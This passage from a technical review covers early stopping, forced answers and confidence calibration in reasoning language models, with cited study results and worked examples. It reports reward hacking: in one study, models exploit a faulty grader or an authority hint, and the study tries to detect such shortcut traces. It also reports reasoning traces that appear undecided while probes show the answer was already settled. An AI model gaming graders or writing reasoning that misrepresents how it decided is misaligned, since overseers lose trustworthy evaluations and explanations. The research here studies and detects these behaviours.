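With ten readings, the reasoner is still 90% confident when it stops, but only 61% of the answers it stops at are right. Someone who tested its calibration at fixed times would have found nothing wrong. (A later section reports how often language models' confidence rises briefly like this as they reason.) The effect is smaller if the readings tend to repeat the same mistake, because rereading then adds fewer new chances to stop at a wrong answer.

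High confidence can be a good reason to stop, as long as the reasoner takes all its earlier work into account. In this example, one sure reading and one unsure reading cancel out and should leave its credence at 50%. If it stops only when sure readings outnumber unsure ones by one, it stops with a credence of 90%, and exactly 90% of those answers are right however many readings it is allowed. For the same reason, a reasoner that stops trial division once its credence passes 90% is still exactly calibrated across the surviving integers.

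### Correcting for how the stop was chosen

The distortion caused by confidence is easy to correct if you know the rule and have a record of the readings. Suppose the reasoner felt unsure twice and then sure. The two unsure readings outweigh the sure one, so you should put the chance that the answer is right at 10%, even though the reasoner reports 90%. If you know only that it was allowed five readings and passed the answer, the right figure is 71%. If you don't know how many readings it was allowed, you can't tell how far to lower its 90%. (A later section covers ways to set stopping thresholds using past results.)

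If you have many interrupted runs and know the average time the sampler spends in each state, you can also correct for stopping by the clock by weighting each final state by one divided by its average time. In the two-state example, each B then counts a third as much as each A, which restores the true 50%. With only one run, you can't tell whether the clock affected the result, so it is better to build in the extra sampler from the start.

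To correct for the starting point, you need to know how far the sampler typically gets before it stops, as well as when it stops. In the five-value example, five steps from 1 cover 57% of the distance to the true average, so you could correct the average result of many such runs. But we know that percentage only because the example is small enough to solve exactly. In a harder problem, you can start groups of samplers from very different places. If their averages differ clearly, as 2.81 and 4.41 do, at least one group has stopped too soon. Even when the averages agree, all the groups may have missed the same region.

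The distortion from a search limit is the hardest to correct for. If you know that a chess program searched four moves ahead, you know that it didn't consider anything later, but you don't know what it missed. You can estimate how much to distrust its scores on average from its record in similar positions, but you have to search further to find out whether it is about to lose a bishop in this one.

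## Language models forced to answer before they finish reasoning

A *reasoning model* is a language model trained to write out its thinking, called a *reasoning trace*, before it answers. The trace can run to thousands of words for one problem. A *forced early answer* is the answer a model gives when someone cuts off its trace and makes it answer at once. Researchers can force an answer at any point in a trace and mark it right or wrong, which gives them a performance profile for the model.

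### How researchers cut a trace

The method is older than today's reasoning models. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues asked a language model to think step by step about multiple-choice questions. Its reasoning was usually about four sentences long. They removed sentences from the end and asked for the answer again. The reasoning changed the model's answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of fairly easy science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems.

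Reasoning can change a model's answers without making them much more accurate. On a set of logic questions, the reasoning affected the answers more than on any other task except algebra, but it raised accuracy only from 42% to 43%.

In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026) applied a similar test to much longer traces. They let the model finish each problem once, then cut the recorded trace at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of its length. In a *hard stop*, they inserted a marker that ended the reasoning, though the model could still write a short explanation before its answer. In a stricter version, they also began the answer for the model, for example by opening the box that a mathematical answer goes in. They warned the model at the start that a user might interrupt.

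*An Empirical Study of LLM Reasoning Ability Under Strict Output Length Constraint* (2025) describes inserting a "Time's Up!" message shortly before the length limit, so that the model has enough room to give a conclusion.

### Accuracy mostly rises with more reasoning

Wu and colleagues' main tests used three models that anyone can download: Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral Small 1.2. The tasks were school arithmetic, programming problems and two sets of competition mathematics, the harder of which came from the AIME, an American high-school competition.

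Accuracy was generally higher the later the reasoning was cut off, so the models behaved much like anytime algorithms. There were a few exceptions, including some late cuts that gave slightly better results than no cut. Wu and colleagues found no significant difference between cutting at the end of a paragraph and cutting mid-thought with Qwen3-8B.

The effect of cutting reasoning short varied with the difficulty of the problem, which the averages don't show. Wu and colleagues sorted the AIME problems by the length of the uncut trace, as a rough measure of difficulty. Most of the harm was on problems with traces of intermediate length. Cutting had almost no effect on the problems with the shortest traces, because the models could solve them with little reasoning, and it did little harm on those with the longest traces, which the models usually got wrong anyway. This grouping would be useful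 to a model at a deadline, but the length of the full trace is available only once the model has finished reasoning.

The same study reports accuracy falling by up to 60% in a separate test, in which the researchers changed the problem while the model was working on it. Some models expressed doubt about the change and continued with the old problem. The drop reflects a failure to take in new information rather than an effect of stopping early.

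### Reasoning that moves into the answer

When the models were forced to stop reasoning early on a difficult problem, they often continued in the space meant for the answer. Wu and colleagues call this *reasoning leakage*. These answers were up to ten times as long as those given after full reasoning.

In one programming problem, the model had to decide whether closing a given road would lengthen the shortest route between two towns. When its reasoning was cut off early, it began writing the program but kept reasoning in the comments, which are notes that a computer ignores. It proposed a rule, tested it on an example, found that it failed, wrote "So I'm stuck again", and tried another rule. The stricter type of hard stop made little difference in programming, because the model could still reason in comments. In mathematics, it made the answers shorter but less accurate.

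Leakage can make a curve of accuracy against reasoning length misleading. Suppose a full trace takes 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the answer normally takes 500. Cutting the trace off at 10% should reduce the total from 10,500 tokens to 1,500. If the answer grows tenfold, the total is 6,000, or 57% of the original instead of 14%. The model may still give a good answer, but it has used much of the time that the interruption was meant to save.

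How much reasoning leaks into the answer depends on the model and on how researchers measure it. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, searched the answers for reopened reasoning sections and for words such as "wait" and "hmm". Qwen3.5-4B showed these signs after nearly half of early stops and many later ones. Gemma 4 E4B's rate fell from about 20% after early stops to almost zero after later ones. GPT-OSS-20B showed almost none. This search misses answers that work through the problem again without these signs, so measuring answer length is a useful second check.

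### Asking the model to hurry

Wu and colleagues also tried a gentler interruption, which asked the model to finish quickly but let it decide how much more to think. Qwen3 and GPT-OSS usually wrote less, while Magistral changed little. Accuracy barely fell on easy problems but fell by up to 30% on hard ones, mostly because the models sometimes stopped reasoning almost immediately. Wu and colleagues call this *panic*, which they define as ending the reasoning after using less than 1% of the remaining space. The table gives the panic rates for GPT-OSS-20B.

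| Point at which the request arrived | Panic on AIME problems | Panic on programming problems |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 5% |
| 30% | 31% | 8% |
| 50% | 19% | 7% |
| 70% | 11% | 6% |
| 90% | 5% | 5% |

On the AIME problems, the model was most likely to give up when it had the most work left. In one case, it had to find the probability that a lottery player has won the grand prize, given that she has won some prize. Before the interruption, it had correctly worked out that 115 draws win a prize and that one of them wins the grand prize, so the probability is 1/115. Asked to hurry, it repeated the count correctly but wrote the final fraction as 1/105, an error in a step that needed almost no further thought. One case can't show that the request caused the error, but it does show that a model can reach a correct interim conclusion and still give a wrong answer when hurried.

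### The best stopping point in hindsight

A system can try to detect when a model has reasoned enough, instead of stopping it at fixed points. Nguyen and colleagues tested ten published methods for this on five models and eight benchmarks covering mathematics, science, programming and factual accuracy. They recorded one full trace for each question and replayed it to test every method on the same reasoning. They also counted any extra text a method needed to determine when to stop.

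The table gives the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B. DEER tries out short continuations at turning points in the trace, and TERMINATOR uses a separately trained predictor.

| Stopping point | Mathematics and science | Programming | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 38.1% | 38.5% | 53.6% |
| Chosen by TERMINATOR | 45.0% | 41.0% | 54.9% |
| Chosen by DEER | 77.3% | 52.8% | 59.4% |
| Full reasoning | 82.4% | 51.0% | 61.1% |
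| Best budget in hindsight | 89.4% | 62.4% | 70.3% |

No early-stopping method did best in every setting. Those that matched the accuracy of full reasoning usually didn't shorten it much, and for most methods the most common failure was stopping too soon. On the factual benchmarks, Qwen3.5-4B was less accurate with DEER (46.5%) than with no reasoning (52.4%).

For the last row, Nguyen and colleagues forced an answer after several amounts of reasoning and, for each question, picked the smallest amount that gave the right answer. This scores higher than full reasoning partly because a model sometimes reaches the right answer and then abandons it. But it also gives the model several attempts and counts the question as correct if any of them succeeds. A model that guessed independently among four options at each of five stopping points would have a 25% chance of being right on each guess, but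 a 76% chance of being right at least once. Real answers from the same trace are not independent, so the effect is smaller, but it still inflates the score.

Nobody can use this method in practice, because choosing the stopping point requires the answer key. A better stopping rule may recover some of the gap between 82.4% and 89.4% if it can detect that a model is about to abandon a good answer, but it can't recover the part that comes from lucky guesses.

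### When more reasoning makes the answer worse

If a model gives a right answer at one point and a wrong one later, the extra reasoning may have led it to the wrong answer. The first answer may also have been lucky, because the model picks its words partly at random and can give different answers from the same trace. On GPT-OSS-20B's traces for graduate-level science questions, when one method had stopped at a right answer, later stops gave a wrong one 13% of the time. That figure doesn't separate the two explanations, and it also depends on where the methods stopped.

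Nguyen and colleagues picked stopping points at random and generated eight answers at each. They then found the best-fitting sequence of success rates that never fell from one stopping point to the next, and calculated how large the apparent falls would be from chance alone if those were the true rates.

Suppose four of the eight answers are right at the first point, six at the second and five at the third. The observed rates are 50%, 75% and 62.5%, and the best-fitting sequence that never falls is 50%, 68.75% and 68.75%. Comparing each observed rate with each later one gives falls of 0, 0 and 12.5 percentage points, or about 4.2 on average. With eight answers at each point, chance alone would produce an average fall of about 5 points, so this trace gives no sign that the extra reasoning did harm.

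Across the real traces, the average fall was 1.17 points larger than chance would produce. The largest excess, 3.55 points, was for GPT-OSS-20B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. A second measure, based on how poorly the never-falling sequence fitted the data, also exceeded its chance level in every setting. Its overall value was 0.587.

The effect is therefore real but small, averaging about one point, and that average could come from a few traces with large falls. More reasoning usually helps, so stopping every model early to protect its first right answer would be a mistake. But a stopping method can't assume that a right answer will stay right. Some methods do assume this, such as those that search for the shortest sufficient trace by repeatedly halving the range.

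### Right answers with too little support

An early answer can be correct even when the reasoning before the cut doesn't establish it. Nguyen and colleagues had another language model score, from 10 to 100, how well that reasoning supported each answer. The table gives the average scores for correct answers by GPT-OSS-20B.

| Stopping point | Graduate-level science | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 85.2 | 88.8 |
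| Chosen by DEER | 66.3 | 79.0 |
| Chosen by TERMINATOR | 25.3 | 28.7 |

The loss varied by model. On the same science questions, DEER reduced Qwen3.5-4B's score by only 3.6 points. Even full reasoning wasn't always well supported, so choosing a better stopping point can't fix every gap.

A low score doesn't prove that the model guessed. The model may have recalled a fact without writing down the basis for it, and the scoring model could judge only the text. But a user who wants to check the answer also has only that text. A benchmark that marks answers only as right or wrong gives full credit to a correct answer even when the text gives a reader no good reason to accept it.

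### Did the model already believe it?

A model's forced answer may be one it had already reached, one it worked out on the spot, one it copied from its trace, or a guess it made because it had to write something.

In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, Caroline is "three times older" than Ben, Ben is "two times older" than Chris, and Chris is 4. A very small model, Qwen3-1.7B, was still working out what "times older" meant when it had to answer. It wrote 12, then worked through the problem underneath and got 24. It is hard to describe the 12 as a belief the model already held, because the model replaced it as soon as it did the calculation.

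On other questions, models seem to settle on an answer early. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, made Qwen3-4B answer at successive steps of its reasoning and found that its answer changed on only 32% of questions. Stopping early saved about 500 tokens per question and lowered accuracy by 2%.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, looked for the answers of two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, before they finished reasoning. They forced answers, trained a *probe* (a small program that predicts the model's final answer from its internal activity), and used another language model to identify which answer, if any, the reasoning had reached so far.

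On general-knowledge questions, the probe and the forced answers usually revealed the final answer long before the trace did. When asked what "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe had predicted its final answer with over 90% confidence since before the first word. The probe's confidence stayed above 90% throughout 215 of the model's 522 traces on such questions, although a reader of those traces would have thought the model was undecided.

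On graduate-level science questions, by contrast, the probe, the forced answers and the reader all started near chance and improved together, especially for DeepSeek-R1, so the trace better reflected what the model had worked out. Even on general-knowledge questions, reconsiderations and changes of direction were about twice as common in traces where the probe was less confident, so they were at least partly genuine.

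A probe shows that a model's internal activity contains information, but not that the model uses it. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, tested whether it does by altering that activity. They could predict whether a model would use an outside tool, in some cases before it had written any reasoning. Pushing the activity towards the opposite choice changed what the model did in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test. The model then often gave reasons for the new choice in its trace. This is stronger evidence than a probe alone that the model already favoured one choice, at least for this simple kind of decision.

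### Answers that don't exist until late

Models show less sign of deciding early on problems that require calculation. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports that, after the first step, a model could correctly answer fewer than 5% of the problems it eventually got right. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) found that forced answers to arithmetic problems usually became right and stayed right only near the end of the trace.

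Researchers can also mistake a probe's detection of the next word for detection of a decision. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles that required choosing among several named candidates. Just before the reasoning trace first named a wrong candidate, their probe identified that name 97% of the time. At the same point, a probe trained to identify the model's final answer was right only 22% of the time, against 19% by chance. With a different model and general-knowledge questions, the final answer was easier to identify than the candidate about to be named. This fits the contrast between recall and calculation, but the tests differed in too many ways to identify the cause.

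If the trace already states a candidate answer, the model may repeat it. In *MamaReason*, Adewuyi, Adepoju and colleagues (2026) studied a medical model that often hit its length limit before giving a diagnosis in the required form. In 75 of 94 such cases, the unfinished trace had already stated a choice. When the researchers made the model give a final answer, it gave the same diagnosis in 67 of the 75. In one of the others, it changed a wrong diagnosis of juvenile arthritis to the correct one, bone cancer. The final answer can also omit details from the trace. One trace blamed a haemorrhage after childbirth on a clotting disorder, but the final answer left out the disorder and counted as wrong under the researchers' scoring.

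Another way to see how settled an answer is is to let the model continue from the cut. Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, kept the first 75% of each trace and had the model write a new ending. On hard science problems, GPT-OSS-120B reached the same answer 66% of the time when the original was right, but only 22% when it was wrong. Many traces could therefore still have ended in more than one way after three quarters of the reasoning. A single forced answer doesn't show this, and a multiple-choice format has no option for "not worked out yet", which is the answer Staffel's detective would give.

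A wrong forced answer doesn't prove that the model lacked the right one, either. In smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1, Boppana and colleagues found that the probe became more accurate during the trace while forced answers did not. They suggest that the unfamiliar prompt may be to blame. A forced answer is therefore good evidence of what someone will get by interrupting a model in that way, but weaker evidence of what the model believed beforehand. It is most informative about the model's earlier state when a probe agrees with it and further reasoning leaves it unchanged. (The next section considers how well a model's confidence at such a point predicts success.)

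### Evidence from small, open models

Researchers must be able to see and edit a model's trace to cut it and insert a message. The companies behind the leading proprietary models generally don't allow this, so most of the evidence comes from models that anyone can download. The five models in Nguyen and colleagues' audit are small, with at most about 20 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Wu and colleagues tried to imitate the test on GPT-5.4-Mini by turning off its built-in reasoning and having it write its thoughts as part of the answer. Leakage and panic both appeared, but the model was much less capable in this mode, so the result may not apply to its normal reasoning.

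Results from small models don't extend straightforwardly to larger ones. GPT-OSS-120B panicked more often than GPT-OSS-20B (53% of the time versus 31%) but leaked less. Boppana and colleagues found that the largest version of DeepSeek-R1 settled general-knowledge answers earlier than the small ones. A stronger model might therefore lose less accuracy when interrupted on a familiar question, but its trace would be a poorer guide to when it had settled on an answer.

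The tests also mostly involve one self-contained question and one interruption. An agent stopped halfway through changing a large program may leave the work unusable, and forcing an answer to a mathematics problem can't reveal that risk. The failures may not be permanent. Wu and colleagues suggest training models on simulated interruptions, with penalties for leakage and panic, but haven't tested this.

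## How well confidence midway through reasoning predicts success

Someone who interrupts a model usually has no answer key, so they may have to decide from the model's confidence at that point alone whether to use its answer or let it continue.

### Calibration and ranking

Researchers usually measure calibration with the *expected calibration error*. They sort a model's answers into groups with similar confidence. For each group, they find the gap between the average confidence and the share of correct answers. They then average the gaps, weighting each gap by the number of answers in its group. The table does this for 100 invented answers.

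| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap | Gap × share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 10 points | 5 points |
| 60% | 30 | 15 | 50% | 10 points | 3 points |
| 30% | 20 | 9 | 45% | 15 points | 3 points |

The calibration error is 11 percentage points, or 0.11. The model is overconfident in the first two groups and underconfident in the third, and both kinds of gap increase the error.

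This model could reduce its error to zero by reporting 64% for every answer, since 64 of the 100 are right, much like the reasoner that gives every integer a credence of 10%. Researchers therefore also measure how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure, *AUROC*, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for one no better than chance. The answers in the table have an AUROC of 0.68, which would fall to 0.5 if the model reported 64% every time.

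Real models can have the same problem. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of training models to report their confidence. One gave a 30-billion-parameter model a calibration error of only 0.023 on mathematics problems, but an AUROC of 0.508.

Trial division gives calibrated confidence at every stage, so further divisions improve only how well that confidence ranks primes above other numbers. Across the 100 integers from 2,401 to 2,500, the AUROC for this ranking is 0.5 before the first division, 0.93 after four and 0.99 after fourteen.

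### Confidence in what?

Partway through a problem, a reasoner's confidence in its current answer can differ from its confidence that it will eventually succeed. Suppose it is checking whether 2,491 is prime. After four divisions, its best guess is that the number isn't prime, and it should be only 55% confident in that guess. But it can be almost certain that it will get the right answer if it finishes. The first confidence matters if the reasoner has to stop there, while the second matters to someone deciding whether to give it more time.

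Some studies use "confidence" to mean other things, such as whether the next step will be useful or how strongly a model's probabilities favour one next word over the others. These measures may help predict success, but there is no reason to expect a model to be right 80% of the time when it scores 80% on one of them.

### Long research tasks

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, studied *agents*, language models that take many steps using outside tools. They tested five models that anyone can download, with 27 billion to a trillion parameters, and gave each model eight attempts at each of 646 difficult questions. The agents searched the web and read pages, taking up to 80 steps, and reported their confidence from 0 to 100 at each step. For attempts of at least 11 steps, the researchers compared confidence at different points with the final outcome.

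| Point in the attempt | Mean confidence | Success rate | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway | 77.05% | 30.77% | 0.4629 | 0.60 |
| End | 64.99% | 30.77% | 0.3422 | 0.85 |

In both rows, the calibration error is almost exactly the difference between mean confidence and the success rate. This happens only if the models are overconfident at practically every level of confidence. Lowering all the confidence figures would reduce the error, but it wouldn't improve the ranking, which was poor until the end, with an AUROC below 0.70 even after 90% of an attempt.

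The halfway figures look worse than they are because the main prompt had agents estimate how likely the current step was to find relevant information, not how likely they were to succeed. An agent can be right that a search will turn up something relevant and still fail the task. Li, Yu and colleagues therefore tried two other prompts with one of the models that asked for the probability that the current path would lead to the right answer. In one, the model gave this probability just before each search or page visit. In the other, a separate call to the model reviewed the attempt so far. The ranking was again weak early on and improved sharply near the end. They compared the three methods only on ranking, so the error of 0.4629 applies to the question about the current step.

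The ranking is probably weak because agents often abandon one line of search for another. In one attempt, the agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% while it searched for one clue at a time, then rose to 95% when it combined the clues and found Francis L. Bartels. The early figures described searches that it later gave up. Prompts about the current path have the same problem, since an agent can correctly doubt that path and then succeed on another.

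The researchers detected changes of direction by looking for phrases such as "let me try a different approach". They found at least one in 87% of attempts on the main web-browsing benchmark, with an average of 8.5 per attempt. Confidence had almost no correlation with success in the five steps before the last change, but a correlation of 0.3 to 0.5 five steps after it. The same pattern held among easy, medium and hard questions for the one model they checked. But steps after the last change are also closer to the end of the attempt, so confidence may predict success better there partly because more of the work is done.

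Confidence halfway through a task predicted success better in programming tasks, with AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.78 for the three models tested. Agents changed direction less often on these tasks. A command that alters a file affects everything that follows, whereas an agent can abandon a web search without consequences.

On research tasks, acting on an agent's confidence midway helped little. If you predicted failure for every attempt with confidence below 80% at the halfway point, you would be right 68% of the time, compared with about 62% if you predicted failure for all attempts regardless of confidence. At the end, the same rule's predictions of failure would be right 95% of the time, but it would miss more than half of the failures. One system in the study made the agent stop and replan whenever its confidence fell. Another let it finish, then restarted it if its final confidence was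 low. The restarts produced more correct answers in a similar number of steps.

An outside observer may notice trouble sooner than the agent does. At the halfway point, a second model that looked for signs such as repeated failed searches predicted success with an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.56 for the agent's own confidence on the same benchmark. At the end, the agent's confidence predicted success better, with an AUROC of 0.93 compared with 0.81 for the second model.

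### Confidence along a single reasoning trace

Even without tools or changes of direction, the same level of confidence can mean different things at different points in a trace. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) compares three versions of one 7-billion-parameter model, each trained differently. One version imitated correct solutions written by a larger model. Another was trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each right answer. The third, a *distilled* version, wrote its own solutions and learned to match the larger model's probabilities for each next word. The researchers measured confidence by how strongly each version's probabilities favoured a few possible next words, then compared confidence in traces that ended in right and wrong answers on competition mathematics.

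| Training | Early in the trace | Late in the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Right traces more confident | Right traces more confident |
| Reinforcement | Little difference | Right traces more confident |
| Distillation | Right traces more confident | Wrong traces more confident |

These differences affect how the confidence can be used. Voting among only the most confident tenth of complete traces, rather than all of them, raised the reinforcement-trained version's average accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8% but lowered the distilled version's from 58.5% to 53.5%. The distilled version's confidence was more useful for stopping unpromising traces when the researchers ignored the last 40% of each trace. A system using this rule would have to estimate how much of a trace it had completed.

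This is evidence that a model's internal probabilities can help predict success midway through reasoning, at least in mathematics and for this one base model. It concerns only ranking, so it gives no reason to read the figures as chances of success. The probes described in the previous section predict which answer a model will give, not whether that answer is right.

Early confidence can also mean that a model didn't get its answer from its reasoning. In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models a way to cheat, such as a hint that a Stanford professor thought the answer was a particular number, or training with a faulty grader that accepted any multiple of 5. They counted a trace as a shortcut if its answer passed only because of the hint or the fault. Confidence in the final answer was usually high near the start of shortcut traces, but rose gradually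 in honest ones. For a small model given the professor's hint, their measure of early confidence separated the two with an AUROC of 0.78 in mathematics and 0.64 in programming.

These figures measure how well shortcuts were detected, not mistakes. The professor's hint was always correct, so the answers the model took from it were right, while the answers it gave to exploit the faulty grader were wrong. Early confidence is also normal when a model recalls a fact, but more suspicious when the answer should take a long calculation.

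A model's confidence can also jump briefly for an answer that it soon drops. In *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Temporal Reasoning Aggregation*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) had a small version of DeepSeek-R1 give a provisional answer at each step of its reasoning on hard mathematics problems. Its accuracy was 44% when it stopped as soon as confidence was high, compared with 55% when it reasoned in full. Part of this loss comes from the selection effect described earlier.

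One remedy is to check whether an answer persists over several steps. In one setting, 70% of an answer's score is the share of the last five steps that produced it, and 30% is its average confidence in those steps. The model stops reasoning when the score reaches 0.8. An answer that has just appeared with 99% confidence scores 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.99, or 0.44, so the model continues. One that appeared in four of the five steps with an average confidence of 95% scores 0.85, so the model stops. With Qwen3-8B, this method used 70% of the usual text and lowered average accuracy on mathematics from 80.5% to 79.3%. The model can still stop on a wrong answer, because it can repeat the same mistake for five steps.

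### When confidence grows equally for right and wrong answers

Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, studied models that answer questions about images. They calculated the probability that a model assigned to its final answer at each earlier point in the trace. On visual mathematics problems, this probability grew at almost the same rate whether the answer was right or wrong.

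Some growth in confidence is unavoidable, because the researchers chose the answer after seeing where the trace ended. But if the growth reflected better evidence, it should have been larger for right answers than for wrong ones. Welch and colleagues think the trace simply makes its own conclusion easy to predict. Once a model has written "so the length is 3 inches", it will give "3 inches" a high probability whether or not the measurement is correct.

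To test this, researchers hid every mention of the final answer in the trace and recalculated the probabilities. They scored the ranking from 0 (no better than random order) to 1 (perfect). On general-knowledge questions about images, the score rose from 0.14 to 0.48, close to the 0.50 the model achieved without any reasoning. Hiding the same number of random words raised it only to 0.21. On mathematics problems, hiding the answer helped much less, so explicit mentions can't be the whole explanation.

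The researchers got a better measure of confidence by asking a model the same question ten times and taking the share of answers that matched the most common one. With reasoning, the calibration error of this measure fell in all 16 comparisons, while the error of the answer's probability usually rose. But ten answers take about ten times as much computing as one, and agreement between completed traces doesn't directly show how confident a model should be halfway through one.

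### Training confidence before and after reasoning

Poor calibration is avoidable. Finlay and colleagues trained models to report their confidence before they start reasoning and again after they answer. The training rewards a model when its first figure is close to the share of 32 attempts at the same question that succeed, and when its second is close to 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one. Before reasoning, the model can judge only its chances of answering correctly, but afterwards it can also judge its reasoning and answer.

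On mathematics problems similar to those in its training, a 7-billion-parameter model had a calibration error of 0.028 after answering, down from 0.208 before this training. The best method that asks for confidence only once had an error of 0.059. The trained model's AUROC was 0.81. Calibration was worse on unfamiliar material, with an error of 0.296 on a set of obscure factual questions, where the model got only 5% right. Swapping the two training targets increased the error on all three unfamiliar sets, both for this model and for a 30-billion-parameter one.

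Nobody asked these models for their confidence midway through reasoning, but the same approach suggests how to train them to give it. To train a model's confidence in its current answer, developers could force it to answer at that point and use whether the answer is right as the target. For confidence in eventual success, the target could be the share of continuations from that point that end in the right answer. Both would take a lot of extra computing, and a model might still do badly on unfamiliar problems.

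### A test that needs no answer key

One way to check interim credences without knowing the truth is to compare a reasoner's credence now with the average of the credences it might have later, weighted by how likely it is to reach each one. As with logical inductors, the two should be equal. Statisticians call this the *martingale property*.

Trial division passes the test. After four divisions, 22 integers remain and the credence that 2,491 is prime is 10/22. Four more divisions will leave 16 of them. So there is a 16/22 chance that 2,491 survives and the credence rises to 10/16, and a 6/22 chance that it doesn't and the credence falls to 0. The average is

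16/22 × 10/16 + 6/22 × 0 = 10/22.

A reasoner that fails the test can expect to lose money. Suppose its credence that the number is prime is 45%, but it expects that credence to average 60% after four more divisions. It would consider 45 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the number is prime. If it sold a ticket at that price now and bought it back after the divisions, it would expect to lose 15 cents. Whatever makes it expect 60% later is a reason to adopt 60% now.

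This assumes that the reasoner has good reason to trust its later credence. A model whose judgment tends to get worse when it is told to hurry shouldn't adopt the credence it expects to have then. So predictable drift reveals a mistake, but the mistake may be in the later credence. The test also requires both credences to be about the same claim, chosen in advance. It doesn't apply to the curves from Welch and colleagues, who picked each answer after the model had given it.

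It does apply to the models that Finlay and colleagues trained, because a model's chance of solving a question should equal the average chance that each of its possible answers is right. They report average confidence separately for right and wrong answers, and weighting those averages by accuracy gives the following figures.

| Model and questions | Average confidence before reasoning | Average confidence after answering | Answers actually right |
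|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, mathematics | 75% | 77% | 78% |
| 30 billion parameters, mathematics | 93% | 83% | 82% |
| 30 billion parameters, graduate-level science | 89% | 59% | 58% |
| 7 billion parameters, obscure facts | 37% | 35% | 5% |

The larger model's confidence on science questions fell by 30 points on average. Someone who knew this could have lowered the first figure to about 59% without grading any answers, and that estimate would have been almost exactly right.

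The last row shows that passing the test doesn't prove accuracy. The smaller model's confidence in its answers on obscure facts hardly drifted, but it was about 30 points too high both times. A reasoner that assigns every claim 99% and never revises it also passes. The test compares a credence only with later credences, so it can't detect an error they share. Trial division is calibrated because it passes the test at every stage and its last credence always matches the truth.

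### Predictable drift in language models

*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) used this idea to test six language models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1. The models forecast events, considered opinions people had posted for debate, and decided whether a conference should accept a research paper. Another model read each step of the reasoning and estimated, from 0 to 1, how strongly it supported the claim in question.

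For each set-up, the researchers fitted a straight line:

change in belief = *M* × starting belief + constant.

The slope *M* is the *Martingale Score*. It should be zero if the starting belief doesn't help predict the change. A positive score means beliefs that start high tend to rise relative to those that start low, which He and colleagues call *belief entrenchment*. For example, if *M* is 0.1 and two beliefs start 50 points apart, the gap grows by about 5 points on average with each step.

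When a model reasoned step by step on its own, the score was positive in 51 of 54 set-ups. It averaged 0.04 for forecasts, 0.09 for papers and 0.10 for opinions. Telling the models to think critically made little difference overall. When two copies of a model debated each other about a forecast, none of the 18 scores differed significantly from zero.

On forecasting questions, set-ups with Martingale Scores further from zero also made less accurate predictions. The researchers measured accuracy with the *Brier score*, which averages the same squared errors as in the 2,491 example. Always answering 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25. When models reasoned step by step, a Martingale Score of zero went with a Brier score slightly better than 0.25, and a Martingale Score of 0.04 went with a Brier score worse than 0.25. This suggests the later beliefs had become too extreme, though a comparison between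 set-ups can't show that entrenchment caused the errors. The researchers did not establish the same link for decisions about papers, and the opinions had no right answers to compare with.

A positive score alone doesn't distinguish entrenchment from early caution. If a model starts at 60% when its evidence justifies 80%, then moves to 80%, its later belief is the better one. The score may also partly reflect style, since models could express a conclusion more firmly than an opening thought without becoming any surer of it. Random errors in estimating the starting beliefs can't explain the result, because they would push the score below zero. (A starting belief recorded as too high by chance will tend to be followed by an apparent fall.)

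The score also misses any drift that all the beliefs share. If every belief rises by 10 points, the slope is zero even though the rise is predictable. The constant in the fitted line would reveal this drift, so a full check needs both the slope and the constant. Neither would have revealed the smaller model's overconfidence about obscure facts. Detecting that requires at least some questions with known answers.

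## Stopping rules with statistical guarantees

A developer can use a model's confidence to decide when it should stop reasoning, even if that confidence isn't calibrated. The developer can test several confidence thresholds on questions with known answers and use one that rarely causes a mistake. Statistical methods called *risk control* add a guarantee about how often the chosen threshold will cause mistakes on new questions.

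### From a signal to a threshold

The developer first chooses a signal, such as the model's confidence in its current answer, and a *loss*, which defines what counts as a mistake. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (Dong, Qin and Shah, 2026) counts a question as lost if the model would have answered it correctly after full reasoning but answers it wrongly when stopped. The *risk* is the average loss, which here is the share of all questions lost.

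In one of their examples, Qwen3-32B had to work out Allen's age in ten years, given that Darrell's and Allen's ages are in the ratio 7:11 and add up to 162. When forced to answer after 0, 128, 256, 384 and 512 tokens of reasoning, it gave 99, 99, 112, 119 and 109. The last answer is correct, and the model kept giving it in later checks until it finished after 1,060 tokens. A rule that stopped at 512 tokens would therefore save about half the reasoning without changing the final answer, but one that stopped at 256 would give a wrong answer.

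This risk measures only the harm done by stopping, because it excludes questions that the model would have got wrong anyway. Accuracy can't fall by more than the risk, and it may fall by less because stopping sometimes preserves a right answer that the model would have abandoned.

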